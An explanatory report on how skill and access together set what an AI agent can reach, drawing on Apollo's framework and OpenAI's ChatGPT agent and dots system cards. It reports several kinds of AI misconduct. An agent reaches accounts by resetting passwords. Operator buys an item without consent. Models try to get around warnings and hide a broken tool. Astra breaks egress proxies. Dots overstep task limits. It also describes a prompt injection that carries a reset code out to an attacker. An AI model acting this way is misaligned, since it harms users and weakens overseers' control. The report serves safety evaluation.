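# Measuring and reporting what a new AI model or agent version can newly reach

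## What an agent can reach, and why test scores do not show it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions through tools. For example, it might run a search, open a page, fill in a form, and use the result to choose its next step. The agent's text and commands come from a model, which is a trained network. How much an agent can do depends on the model's skill and on the agent's access, which includes the tools and accounts it can use, its network connections, how long it may run, and whether it can contact other agents. A new version can change either skill or access, but benchmark scores, the usual evidence that a new version is better, mostly measure skill.

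Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon for under €200. The model proposes a search. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, passes the proposal to a browser, returns the resulting page to the model, keeps the history, and ends the run when the flight is booked or the budget runs out. A budget is a limit on steps, time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). An agent that needs forty steps to book the flight will fail if its budget is thirty. Permissions are rules for which actions the agent may take with a tool or account. The user might let it read her email to find a frequent-flyer number but not send any.

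What an agent can reach also depends on network egress, the outgoing connections a system can make from the environment where it runs. With no egress and no other route to the web, an agent cannot book a flight, however good its model is. Egress is an ordinary product setting. For the environment where its assistant Claude runs code, Anthropic lets the owners of company accounts choose between no egress, egress only to package managers (services from which programmers download software components; this is the default), and egress to package managers plus any domains the owner lists. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a similar switch for the coding agent Codex, with optional lists of permitted domains and types of web request. To illustrate the danger, the page gives the example of a script that Codex runs at a user's request and that sends part of the user's code history to an attacker's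 server.

People normally learn what has changed in a new version from its system card, the document a developer publishes with a release to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Much of the evidence in a system card consists of scores, so it helps to know what a score measures.

### What a score measures

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that testing "an agent" means testing the harness and the model together. It also distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Even a careful outcome check covers only what the test's designers thought of. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the expected one.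 That run matters to anyone who wants to know what the agent could bring about, but the score counts it as a failure.

The harness can change a score substantially. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench Pro, 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own, Claude Code. With the standard harness, the six leading models fell within 4.9 points of one another. Zhang and colleagues then ran three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from a related benchmark. Changing the harness moved a given model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a given harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. The ranking of the models flipped in six of nine comparisons, the most possible with three models and three harnesses. Some of those flips are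 probably noise, because each combination was run only twice and some of the margins were half a point.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) found the opposite balance. The study ran five open-weight models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for another 12%, and differences between repeated runs for the remaining 18%. Differences in study design may be enough to explain the contrasting results.

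Zhang and colleagues picked models with similar leaderboard scores, so the choice of model could account for little of the variation in their results. One of their harnesses was also deliberately minimal, with no retries or checking. Wang and colleagues used models that varied more in strength and harnesses close to the versions their makers release.

How much the harness matters also depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures whether different harnesses rank the same models in the same order, with higher values meaning more agreement. The estimates range from 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the lower figure is very uncertain (its interval is 0.004 to 0.577). The paper also reports that a harness can change which tasks a system solves without raising its overall score, so two versions could both score 60% but solve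 different tasks.

### Apollo's framework

In November 2023, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation, published *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, which provides terms for distinguishing skill from access. The framework starts from the effects that AI systems have on the world and traces them back first to the system's behaviour, then to its access and abilities, and then to training, security, deployment decisions and the institutions that make those decisions.

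An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that a system has available, such as internet access or an email account. Sharkey and colleagues use affordances to define three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are all the behaviours a system could show given any hypothetical set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are the behaviours it could show right now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could eventually obtain from its present position.

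A system that has all the skill it needs to browse the web has an absolute capability to browse, but without an internet connection it lacks the contextual capability. Adding six-digit numbers can be a reachable capability. A model such as GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but if it can browse, it can find a calculator page and get the sum there. An arithmetic test without the browser would measure the model accurately but understate what the deployed system can do.

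Sharkey and colleagues use a separate term, "propensity", for what a system is inclined to do, which none of the terms above covers. For example, a chatbot that usually refuses a harmful request may still be able to fulfil it.

Affordances come from four places in this account:

- Distribution: how many people interact with the system, and how far other systems depend on it. Public release widens distribution, and so do open-sourcing and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network).
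- Interfaces and scaffolding: screens and the people looking at them, robot arms, code interpreters, plugins, and programs that feed one model's output into another.
- Online training: a system that learns from interaction with a live environment can affect that environment before anyone has released it. A system that trains on a fixed body of text mostly cannot.
- Guardrails, which take affordances away. A filter may block some outputs, or the harness may require human approval before the agent goes online, spends money, runs code or starts copies of itself.

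The third source is easy to overlook. Many accounts of AI oversight mainly distinguish training from deployment, but Sharkey and colleagues argue that this distinction matters only because it roughly tracks access.

The paper's main recommendation is to audit any decision that expands a system's affordances, using risk assessment, scenario planning and tests. It also recommends that developers widen access in stages, with an audit before each one. Read literally, this would require an audit for every new plugin, even if a company ships one a week. The paper says auditing should be proportional to capabilities and affordances, but it gives no scale for either, so it leaves open how large each audit should be. It also deliberately sets aside cost and political viability.

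### Change in reach

A system's reach is everything it could bring about with the access it has and the further access it could obtain from there. It is close to Apollo's reachable capabilities, with the emphasis on results in the world. Write $R(m, a)$ for the reach of model $m$ when it starts with access $a$. If an update replaces model $m_1$ with $m_2$ and access $a_1$ with $a_2$, the change in reach is the set difference

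$$R(m_2, a_2) \setminus R(m_1, a_1),$$

that is, everything the new version can bring about that the old one could not. Subtracting one score from another gives a different quantity. If a new version gains ten tasks and loses ten, its score stays where it was, while its change in reach contains ten items.

Agents often succeed on only some of their attempts, so a claim that an agent "can bring about" an outcome needs to include a success rate and the number of attempts allowed. An agent that succeeds at a task in 2% of independent attempts has about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Whether the task is within its reach depends on whether it is allowed 100 attempts and whether the failures do damage.

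Suppose a tester wants to know what an update to the booking agent does. The tasks involve rebooking passengers after a cancelled flight. The old access is a browser with no logins, and the new access adds the passenger's email and airline account. The tester runs the old and new versions of the agent with each level of access, using the same tasks and budget for all four combinations.

| | Old access | New access |
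|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 8% |
| New model | 10% | 40% |

The new model alone adds 8 points and the new access alone adds 6, but together they add 38, so 24 of the 38 points come from the combination. A developer who tested the new model in the old environment, and separately tried the new logins with the old model, would miss those 24 points and might reasonably expect about 16% with both changes.

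That expectation assumes the gains add. If they multiply instead, the predicted success rate is 40%, because the new model makes success five times as likely and the new access makes it four times as likely, a twentyfold increase from 2%. Multiplication is a sensible guess when a task needs both an opportunity and the skill to use it. A third common method, which multiplies odds instead of probabilities, predicts 32%. The tester can't determine which rule holds from the three separate measurements, and the only way to find out is to run the fourth combination. Zhang and colleagues arrive at the same design for benchmarking. They say a valid comparison must test at least each of two models with each of two harnesses, while holding the tasks, environment, scoring script and stopping rules constant. They would also attach a "Harness Card" to each score, listing details such as the tools, the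 budgets, the permission model and the points at which a human must approve an action.

Real data can look stranger than the invented table. In the browser tasks that Wang and colleagues used, an agent handles hospital paperwork, such as a refused insurance claim, across several web applications. The model Gemma4-26B-A4B completed 11% of them under the Codex harness and 10% under Claude Code. GPT-OSS-120B completed none under Codex and 26% under Claude Code. Starting from Gemma under Codex, changing only the model lowers the completion rate by 11 points, changing only the harness lowers it by one, and changing both raises it by 15. GPT-OSS-120B was probably stopping early under Codex, where it used about 0.1 million tokens per task, compared with about 4 million under Claude Code. These figures are rough because there were only 24 tasks, each run three times. Still, across 20 pairings of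 model and task type, Claude Code's lead with GPT-OSS-120B on these tasks was one of only two leads whose 95% interval excluded zero. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on much weaker evidence. The gap between two Claude models was one task in 15 under three harnesses and three tasks under a fourth.

The 12% interaction share in *MedicalHarness* does not show that real interactions are small, and it can't be compared directly with the 24 points out of 38 in the invented table. The 12% is a share of the variance across a whole grid, including combinations nobody will ship, while the 24 points are part of the gain from an update, which moves from one corner of the grid to the opposite one. In the invented table, the interaction supplies 63% of the gain from the old version to the new one but accounts for only about 17% of the variance under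 the same calculation *MedicalHarness* uses.

### When skill obtains access

Apollo's framework treats absolute capabilities and affordances as independent, so giving a system more access does not change its absolute capabilities. This holds up fairly well, although the harness makes the distinction less clear. Sharkey and colleagues count scaffolding programs as affordances but treat the prompts inside them as part of the system, where they alter its capabilities, so one software update can easily change both affordances and capabilities.

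The other direction is weaker, as the paper concedes. More capable systems are more likely to be stolen and may be better able to copy themselves elsewhere, so capability and access could rise together at the high end. The paper's clearest example is a system whose only contact with the world is a terminal that researchers type into. If the system is skilled enough, it may persuade them to connect it to the internet, so its reachable capabilities are much larger than its tiny contextual capabilities. A 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, suggests that skill can extend access in practice too.

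For example, the booking agent might start with access only to the user's inbox. Many websites send password-reset links by email, so an agent that thinks of requesting one can get into the airline account, and if the airline has stored a card, the agent can use it to pay. Each step uses access gained in the step before. A less skilled model with the same inbox would find the frequent-flyer number and stop. Security engineers calculate something related called a blast radius, which is the set of resources an agent could affect if it misbehaved or an attacker took it over.

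So reach depends on skill both in using access and in getting more of it. This complicates the two-by-two test, because the "old access" column is accurate only if the new model stayed within the old access during the run, and a tester has to check the logs to confirm that. If some of the 10% came from passwords that the model reset for itself, the model had already gained part of the new access.

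The definitions also set no time limit, since reachable capabilities include whatever a system could "eventually" obtain. Even the calculator example is unclear, because a system with a browser can do the sum by opening one page, and one could equally say that it can already add. Stating a budget fixes this. A tester can at least try to measure what a system can reach within fifty steps, or within a day and €100.

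Absolute capabilities are harder to assess. They cover every hypothetical set of affordances, so nobody could list them in full. Sharkey and colleagues say that behavioural tests can show that a system has an ability but cannot conclusively show that it lacks one. They hope that interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, will eventually make this possible, but in 2023 they judged its methods inadequate.

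This makes a change in reach hard to establish, because half of the definition is a negative claim about the old version. If the old version fails a task 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. The task may also be broken, which is the usual explanation when a frontier model scores zero over many trials, according to Anthropic's guide. A tester may therefore report an ability as new when the old version only needed a better prompt, and will certainly miss abilities that nobody tried to elicit. Testing can support a narrower claim: with a given level of access and a given budget, the new version succeeded more often than the old one, with successes and attempts reported for both.

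### Permissions, and other uses of the same words

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of affordances to policy in the *Loss of Control Playbook*, a guide to preparing for AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop. Stix also co-wrote the earlier framework. The Playbook focuses on a system's surroundings, which it divides into deployment context, affordances and permissions, rather than on its capabilities. Policymakers can act on these surroundings, but they have no capability thresholds to regulate by, because researchers do not agree on which capabilities would let a system escape control, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. Within the same army environment, a model that helps to select targets carries very different risks from one that transliterates archive documents.

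The Playbook keeps Apollo's definition of affordances and defines permissions as the authorisations to use capabilities through them. It illustrates the difference with a social media account. An agent may be able to open the site and read posts but lack permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but no way to open the site. Stix and colleagues recommend that deployers ask whether the task needs each affordance, consider every action it could enable, and narrow it through permissions. For permissions, they recommend least privilege, the security principle of granting only what the task requires. They also warn that future systems may persuade people to grant them more affordances and permissions.

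The instruction to consider every action has the same problem as the list of absolute capabilities. Deciding whether a task needs an affordance at all is much easier and probably the more useful half of the advice.

The word "permission" also covers two different things. The harness can enforce a permission, so that the agent's attempt to pay fails, or someone can state it in an instruction and rely on the model to comply. An instruction may change what an agent tends to do, but only an enforced limit removes an action from its reach. The Playbook describes a case where an instruction failed. OpenAI's agent Operator could make purchases, and when a user asked it only to find the cheapest option for one, it bought the item without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before irreversible actions.

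Other frameworks define "capability" and "affordance" differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. In this framework, capabilities are the actions a system can take autonomously with its tools and resources, such as running code or making payments. This is closer to Apollo's contextual capabilities than to skill. Affordances are the system's components and design, including its tools, its access controls and the language model itself, which Apollo would not count as an affordance. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) uses "capability surfaces" to mean the resources an agent may affect, such as files, credentials, the network and cloud services. An internet connection is thus an affordance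 in one paper and a capability surface in another, while the Singapore framework treats searching as the capability.

The Singapore framework is meant to let an organisation sort many agents quickly. Khoo and colleagues apply it to two hypothetical agents. "Researcher" plans, converses and searches the web, and 38 risks in their draft register apply to it. "Vibe Coder", which builds and deploys small web applications, can also run code and manage files and systems, and 48 risks apply to it. After each agent's imagined company judges impact and likelihood, 10 risks remain for Researcher and 25 for Vibe Coder. Part of this gap comes from the stricter threshold used by Vibe Coder's company, so it doesn't reflect only differences between the agents.

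This seems like a workable way to sort agents by what they can touch, and a developer can fill in the form without running any tests. It is less suited to comparing versions, because the list of capabilities stays the same if a new model does the same kinds of things better. In the rebooking example, a company whose agent already had the email and airline logins could truthfully declare no new capabilities even though the agent's success rate rose from 8% to 40%.

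## ChatGPT agent: one release combines a browser, a terminal and connected accounts

An update can also leave a model's measured skill about the same and mainly change what the model can access. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, is an early and fairly well-documented example. Its model came from the same family as o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, as AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* noted the following week. The new parts of the product were mostly its tools.

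### What OpenAI joined

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists four parts of the agent. Two come from earlier products: multi-step web research from deep research, and a remote browser from Operator. The other two are a terminal (a text window for running commands and code) with limited network access, and connectors, which link ChatGPT to a user's accounts with services such as Google Drive.

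OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), from January, describes an agent that viewed web pages as screenshots and used them with a cursor and keyboard. It could order groceries or delete emails, but only through its browser. In May OpenAI replaced Operator's underlying model, GPT-4o, with a version of o3. According to an addendum from OpenAI (2025), the new Operator had o3's coding ability but no native access to a terminal or coding environment. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), from February, describes a system that searched the web, read files the user supplied, and ran Python code in an isolated environment with no internet connection. It could not log in to websites. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), gives this limit as one reason for merging the two products into ChatGPT agent.

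| | Deep research (February) | Operator (May) | ChatGPT agent (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Searching and reading | Acting on sites through a visual browser | Both, with a text browser and a visual one |
| Code | Python, no internet | No native terminal | Terminal with limited downloads |
| Private data | Files the user supplied | Sites the user logged in to | Files, logged-in sites and connectors |

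Operator's failures show why the combination matters. In one test, OpenAI asked it to find a virus genome in a public archive and report the first 60 letters. Operator reached the right page in all ten attempts but never gave the right answer, because it misread or miscounted the letters on the screen. In another test, it created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. OpenAI blamed the screen-and-cursor interface. Operator almost always read long keys from the screenshot instead of copying and pasting them.

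A text browser or a terminal would remove most of that obstacle, but the ChatGPT agent card reports neither test. This is probably partly because OpenAI's risk framework had stopped tracking "model autonomy", the category that included the wallet test, and now tracked AI self-improvement. Still, these were among the results the new tools were most likely to change.

### How data read through one tool leaves through another

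In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, hoping that the agent will follow them instead of the user's. OpenAI's help page for the product, *ChatGPT agent*, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner, checking her calendar and recent emails. While researching, the agent comes across a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to the attacker's website. If the agent complies, it gets the code through the mail connection and sends it through the browser, with both tools working as designed.

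The attack needs an agent that can read strangers' text, access private data, and send data out. Operator could already do all three in one browser once a user logged in to her email. Deep research had less private data to lose, but OpenAI worried that a user might paste in code containing a secret key. Web addresses can carry data, so the agent could leak the key by requesting a page on the attacker's site with the key in the address. OpenAI therefore stopped deep research from constructing addresses or visiting arbitrary ones.

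OpenAI does not list that rule among its mitigations for ChatGPT agent, although it says the list is incomplete. Even if the rule still applies in the text browser, an agent with a visual browser could type the key into a form. Adding a second tool can make a safeguard designed for the first inadequate, and retesting only the first tool would not reveal this.

The terminal raises the same problem. At launch, OpenAI allowed it to make only GET requests, which retrieve data from a server, and only to download images, certain datasets (such as official government ones) and associated information. GET requests are safer than uploads, but their addresses can also carry data, so the protection depends mostly on which servers the terminal may contact. The card doesn't list these servers or make clear whether images could come from any site.

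Three tests in the card bear on attacks through the visual browser. The figures are the share of cases in which the model resisted.

| Attack | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow irrelevant instructions | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Send out data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Fetch sensitive data, then send it out | 58% | 75% | 67% |

In a further test, the agent resisted 99.5% of synthetic attacks in the text browser. It did rather worse against attacks based on what human attackers had found. On both tests of data theft, it did worse than Operator, which it replaced. The card gives no sample sizes for these tests, so it is hard to tell whether the eight-point drop in the last row is noise.

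The last row is the closest to the restaurant example, because the agent has to go and get the data. But the card does not specify whether the data sat behind a connector or on another web page, and it includes no test of data leaving through the terminal. OpenAI says these figures cover only the model's behaviour, without the monitors and other defences around it. For Operator, OpenAI had separately measured one such monitor, which caught 99% of 77 injection attempts and flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI mentions several monitors against injection but gives no catch rates. Outside security testers also tried to make the agent leak data, and OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the attack methods, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI gives no overall success rate for the full system.

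### Limits at launch

Some of the other safeguards limited the agent's access. OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory of users between conversations for the agent, so that an injected instruction could not extract it. OpenAI also blocked certain websites and kept Operator's "watch mode", which paused the run if the user became inactive or left the conversation while the agent was using the visual browser somewhere sensitive, such as an email or bank account. The card ties watch mode to the visual browser, so an agent reading the same emails through a connector would apparently not have triggered it.

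Other safeguards relied on the model's training. OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email, and it did so in 91% of the test cases where it should have, about the same as Operator. OpenAI thinks the true rate was higher because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. For critical actions, the confirmation rate was 100% for financial transactions and changes to permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. The agent was less reliable at refusing tasks that OpenAI never wanted it to do. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator.

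Unlike this training, the network limits, the memory switch and the automatic pause were enforced outside the model. OpenAI said all three applied "at launch" and that it might revisit them, so it could have widened the agent's reach later without changing the model.

### Tests with and without tools

OpenAI's clearest comparison of one model with and without browsing is in the deep research card. It uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. The figures are the share of challenges that deep research solved when allowed 12 attempts.

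| Level | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% |

Most of this gain came from looking up the answers. OpenAI found many runs in which the model had read published solutions, so it recalculated the single-attempt success rates, leaving out runs that had found hints or answers. The rates fell from 62.9% to 59.1% at high-school level, from 56.8% to 39% at collegiate level and from 29.6% to 17.7% at professional level. The new rates were all within the margin of error of the rates without browsing.

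For this reason, OpenAI focused on results without browsing when it tested ChatGPT agent on a revised set of hacking challenges, and found little difference from o3. This makes sense as a measure of skill, since a real target does not come with a published solution. But the product could always browse, so the results describe an agent no customer had. Removing browsing prevented cheating, but it also kept the agent from reading documentation and looking up known flaws, as real attackers do.

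Browsing made little difference on other tasks. Deep research scored 68% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 11% on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, whether or not it could browse. Browsing added four points on unpublished questions about practical laboratory knowledge, whose answers were not online.

The launch post has a cleaner example of what a tool can add. On SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet editing, o3 scored 23.3% and ChatGPT agent scored 35.3%. When OpenAI let the agent edit the spreadsheet files directly, it scored 45.5%. That one extra form of access added about ten points, nearly as much as the 12-point gap between o3 and the agent without it.

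Results on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, are much harder to interpret because the model, the tools and the token budget all changed at once. ChatGPT agent scored 27.4%, well above o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. But the agent had a browser, a terminal and up to 128,000 tokens per answer, while the older models could run Python scripts but had no browser or terminal and only 100,000 tokens. OpenAI tested the older models with the old access and the new model with the new access, but not the other two combinations that the two-by-two test for the booking agent would include.

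### Why OpenAI chose a High rating in biology

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks, defines High capability in biology as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give such help. Its models were already close to the threshold, and it believed that several small improvements could together cause a model to cross it. OpenAI had rated Operator Low in January and deep research Medium in February, when it described its models as "on the cusp" of High.

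The stated reasons are caution and the gradual improvement of the models. They don't include the tools, which is slightly odd because in May OpenAI had mentioned the lack of a terminal when explaining why the o3 version of Operator stayed below High.

Some of the evidence suggests that the tools account for much of the improvement. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version of the agent without safety refusals and found that it performed at roughly o3's level, but better on tasks that benefit from finding and analysing multiple sources. The agent failed on 15 virology questions that o3 also usually failed. On ten questions that depend on a thorough literature search, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. Ten questions are very few, SecureBio had picked ones that o3 typically got wrong, and the card does not specify whether o3 could browse. Still, these results are what one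 would expect if much of the improvement came from retrieval.

SecureBio's work also shows that testers can easily lose track of what they are testing. On two further sets of questions, the agent answered after a single step of about 15 seconds instead of running long chains of searches and code as it had before, and it scored below o3. The card notes an "apparent change" in how the agent functioned but gives no explanation.

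OpenAI also ran a trial in which people with science backgrounds outside biology answered quizzes about two biological threats, once with only search engines and once with the agent available. Average scores went from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI designed the trial to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The participants also used a version of the product with safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about what the underlying model could do with the same tools. The decision seems precautionary. OpenAI did not run the comparison that would separate the model's contribution from that of the tools.

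### What a reader could reconstruct

The card covers the agent's main tools and most important limits, and includes a warning that prompt injections could do more damage because the agent had more tools at once. It does not describe what the earlier products could access. A reader has to find two other documents to learn that Operator had no terminal and that deep research's Python had no internet connection.

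The launch post fills in several more gaps. Connectors were read-only, so the user had to log in through the browser before the agent could act on a connected service. Cookies (small files that keep a user logged in) persisted between sessions, and the agent could repeat a finished task on a schedule. Pro subscribers got 400 messages a month and other paying users got 40, whereas the earlier agent had been available only to Pro users in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). OpenAI also wrote in the launch post that expanded tools and a broader user base made the agent's "overall risk profile" higher. A reader could therefore list the new tools from the card alone, but would need the other documents to work out the change in access. None of these documents gives a maximum running time for a task or identifies the servers the terminal could reach.

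Later changes are even harder to follow. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), have two entries, one for the launch and one from 8 August 2025 that extends the agent to business and university plans. Yet AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, a later entry in a catalogue by outside researchers, records that the agent could use chat history and stored memories. Either OpenAI had turned memory back on without mentioning it in the release notes, or the catalogue entry describes ChatGPT in general.

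OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs users to a successor, ChatGPT Work. On 25 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Work's browser became able to complete tasks on some websites that require a login, and to stay logged in for future tasks. It still asks for confirmation before consequential actions such as payments. But OpenAI now invites users to hand over a task and "step away while it keeps working", whereas in July 2025 watch mode paused the agent on sensitive sites as soon as the user left. Dots, the assistants described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, have wider access than Work.

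## Dots: the same model as an always-on agent

Dots are personal agents in ChatGPT that keep working after the user closes the app. OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026 with a new appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The model had been on the market since 3 September and only its surroundings changed, so dots are a cleaner case than ChatGPT agent, where both changed at once. The appendix covers in detail how the model behaves in its new surroundings, but gives much less detail on what it can newly bring about there.

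### What a dot can use

Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser. It works with connected tools, takes on recurring jobs, and follows up through ChatGPT, text messages, email and Slack. It often delegates parts of a job to other agents, called subagents. According to OpenAI's release notes, the user sets the goal, connects the apps and defines what the dot may do on its own. Two dots running on the same model can therefore differ a great deal in what they can reach.

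In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. For this, the dot needs the purchase details (probably from the user's email) and a browser, and it has to check the price without being asked. An assistant that only responds to requests could have the same details and browser but wouldn't check the price on its own.

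The appendix does not list the tools that users can connect, the number of subagents a dot may start, or the servers its cloud computer may contact. The network limits matter more with this model than with earlier ones because it may be able to break them if it tries. Sandbox Bench is a hacking test whose targets include egress proxies, programs that control outgoing connections. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded against 10 of the 22 targets, including one proxy, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded against only one target, which was not a proxy.

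### The card's change log

OpenAI recorded the new appendix in a change log at the top of the Astra card. By 20 October the log had six dated entries. Two from 9 September clarify the alignment results and revise a section on how the model reasons about being graded or monitored. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on the HealthBench benchmark after finding a misconfiguration. It also added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and noted that some alignment tests had changed. The sixth entry records the addition of the dots appendix.

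The log dates changes in access, and the same document reports tests of both the model and the product. The ChatGPT agent card gave readers nothing like this. The note about changed tests is also useful because Astra now has two scores under some test names.

But the HealthBench entry gives neither the old scores nor the new ones, and one of the edits on 9 September removed a comparison plot. A copy of the card saved on 3 September has the same title but doesn't mention dots. The bigger limitation is that the log tracks only edits to the card, and a dot can gain a tool without anyone editing the card. Texting shows that the card can differ from what a dot can do at the time. The September appendix lists text messages among a dot's channels, but OpenAI's release notes date the start of texting to 28 October, as a beta for Pro subscribers in the United States run through an outside company,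 Linq.

A model name can also refer to several versions. OpenAI warns that the card's comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. The log does not track these later versions.

### Does a longer deadline change behaviour?

OpenAI says that persistence and multi-agent setups are not new, but that the time budget is a new setting. A dot's time budget "guides how long they work", so it is closer to a deadline given to the model than to an ordinary budget, which ends a run when the agent has used it up. The product combines the time budget with a setting for reasoning effort. The appendix does not give the time budgets that customers' dots get.

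OpenAI reran some of its alignment tests with deadlines of up to one year to see whether long deadlines change the model's behaviour. The model had a clock and a tool for waiting. The time was simulated, so a wait of several months presumably moved the clock forward.

Two of the tests produced enough failures to compare. In the first, a warning prohibits an action, and the model fails if it tries to get around the warning. In the second, the search tool does not work, and the model fails if it does not disclose the problem in its final answer.

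| Setting | Tried to get around a warning | Did not admit the search tool was broken |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 17.2% | 3.0% |
| 30 minutes | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| 4 hours | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| One year | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Maximum reasoning effort | 17.4% | 1.6% |

The model tried to get around explicit warnings slightly less often when deadlines were longer. OpenAI cautions against reading much into this fall, because the model spent less simulated time on tasks at the one-year setting and may have engaged less. The overall rate, roughly one run in six, seems more important than the trend. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and the runs lacked the outer safeguards that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts.

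On the broken search tool, the failure rate at every setting is far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 77.8%, as OpenAI emphasises. However, the rates with a time budget are 1.5 to 2 times the rate at maximum reasoning effort.

Other tests produced almost no failures. One involved Auto-review, a second model that checks certain commands before they run outside the agent's sandbox (its closed-off working area) and blocks those it judges unsafe. Astra never completed a prohibited action at any of the four deadlines. It also left alone a honeypot, a tempting target OpenAI had planted in difficult hacking problems. This is meaningful because GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the honeypot in 59.6% of cases at maximum reasoning effort.

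Most of these tests, though, gave Astra a long deadline but not the accounts and cloud computer that a dot has. Auto-review is the only one that OpenAI mentions repeating in the dots harness, with similar results. Also, a model that is given a year but finishes early has not been tested over a year of work. The tests are decent evidence that a distant deadline does not by itself make Astra push harder against limits, but weak evidence about how a dot behaves after months of collecting memories, half-finished jobs and old permissions.

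### The same model in two harnesses

OpenAI also compared Astra in the dots harness and in the harness of Codex, its coding agent. It ran the model in simulated workplaces and checked for actions such as unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access. OpenAI picked the cases most likely to go wrong. Severe misalignment appeared in 0.84% of runs with dots, slightly less than with Codex.

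Each harness used its own confirmation policy, the instructions that tell the model when to ask the user before acting. OpenAI wrote a new policy for dots, and the dots harness gave it higher priority than Codex gives its own. The dots harness may therefore be riskier than the Codex harness, with the stricter policy offsetting the added risk. Running the dots harness with the Codex policy would have separated the effect of the harness from that of the policy. The comparison still shows whether the product as shipped behaves worse than Codex, which is what a customer would want to know.

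The same applies to Auto-review, which OpenAI adapted with extra instructions for dots. To test it, OpenAI took real runs from its employees' dots and had Astra edit them so that an acceptable action became unacceptable, for example by deleting the part of a message in which the user had allowed it. The test included 30 such cases in each of six categories, including data disclosure and spending money. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often Auto-review blocked ordinary work. Auto-review was somewhat weaker at catching bad actions when it was unclear whether the user had given permission.

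### When permissions change during the work

When an agent works for weeks, some of its instructions will stop applying before it finishes. A user may allow a dot to share a document on Monday and change her mind on Wednesday. OpenAI built a test in which each episode has one task and something, such as a permission or the scope of the job, changes partway through. Dots passed 45 of 49 episodes (91.8%), including all 17 in which a permission changed explicitly. The four failures involved some ambiguity about what the dot was allowed to do.

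The samples are small, so with 45 passes in 49, the 95% interval for the true pass rate runs from about 80% to 98%. Even the perfect result on explicit changes is compatible with a failure rate of up to 16%. The test matters mainly for limits given as instructions rather than limits the harness enforces.

In a second new test, the dot gets a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same environment. What the dot is allowed to do often changes between tasks without the user saying so, and it has to infer the limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of runs for overstepping the task when there were five tasks in the middle, and 19.7% when there were ten. None of the violations was severe. They typically involved carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, or editing a shared document.

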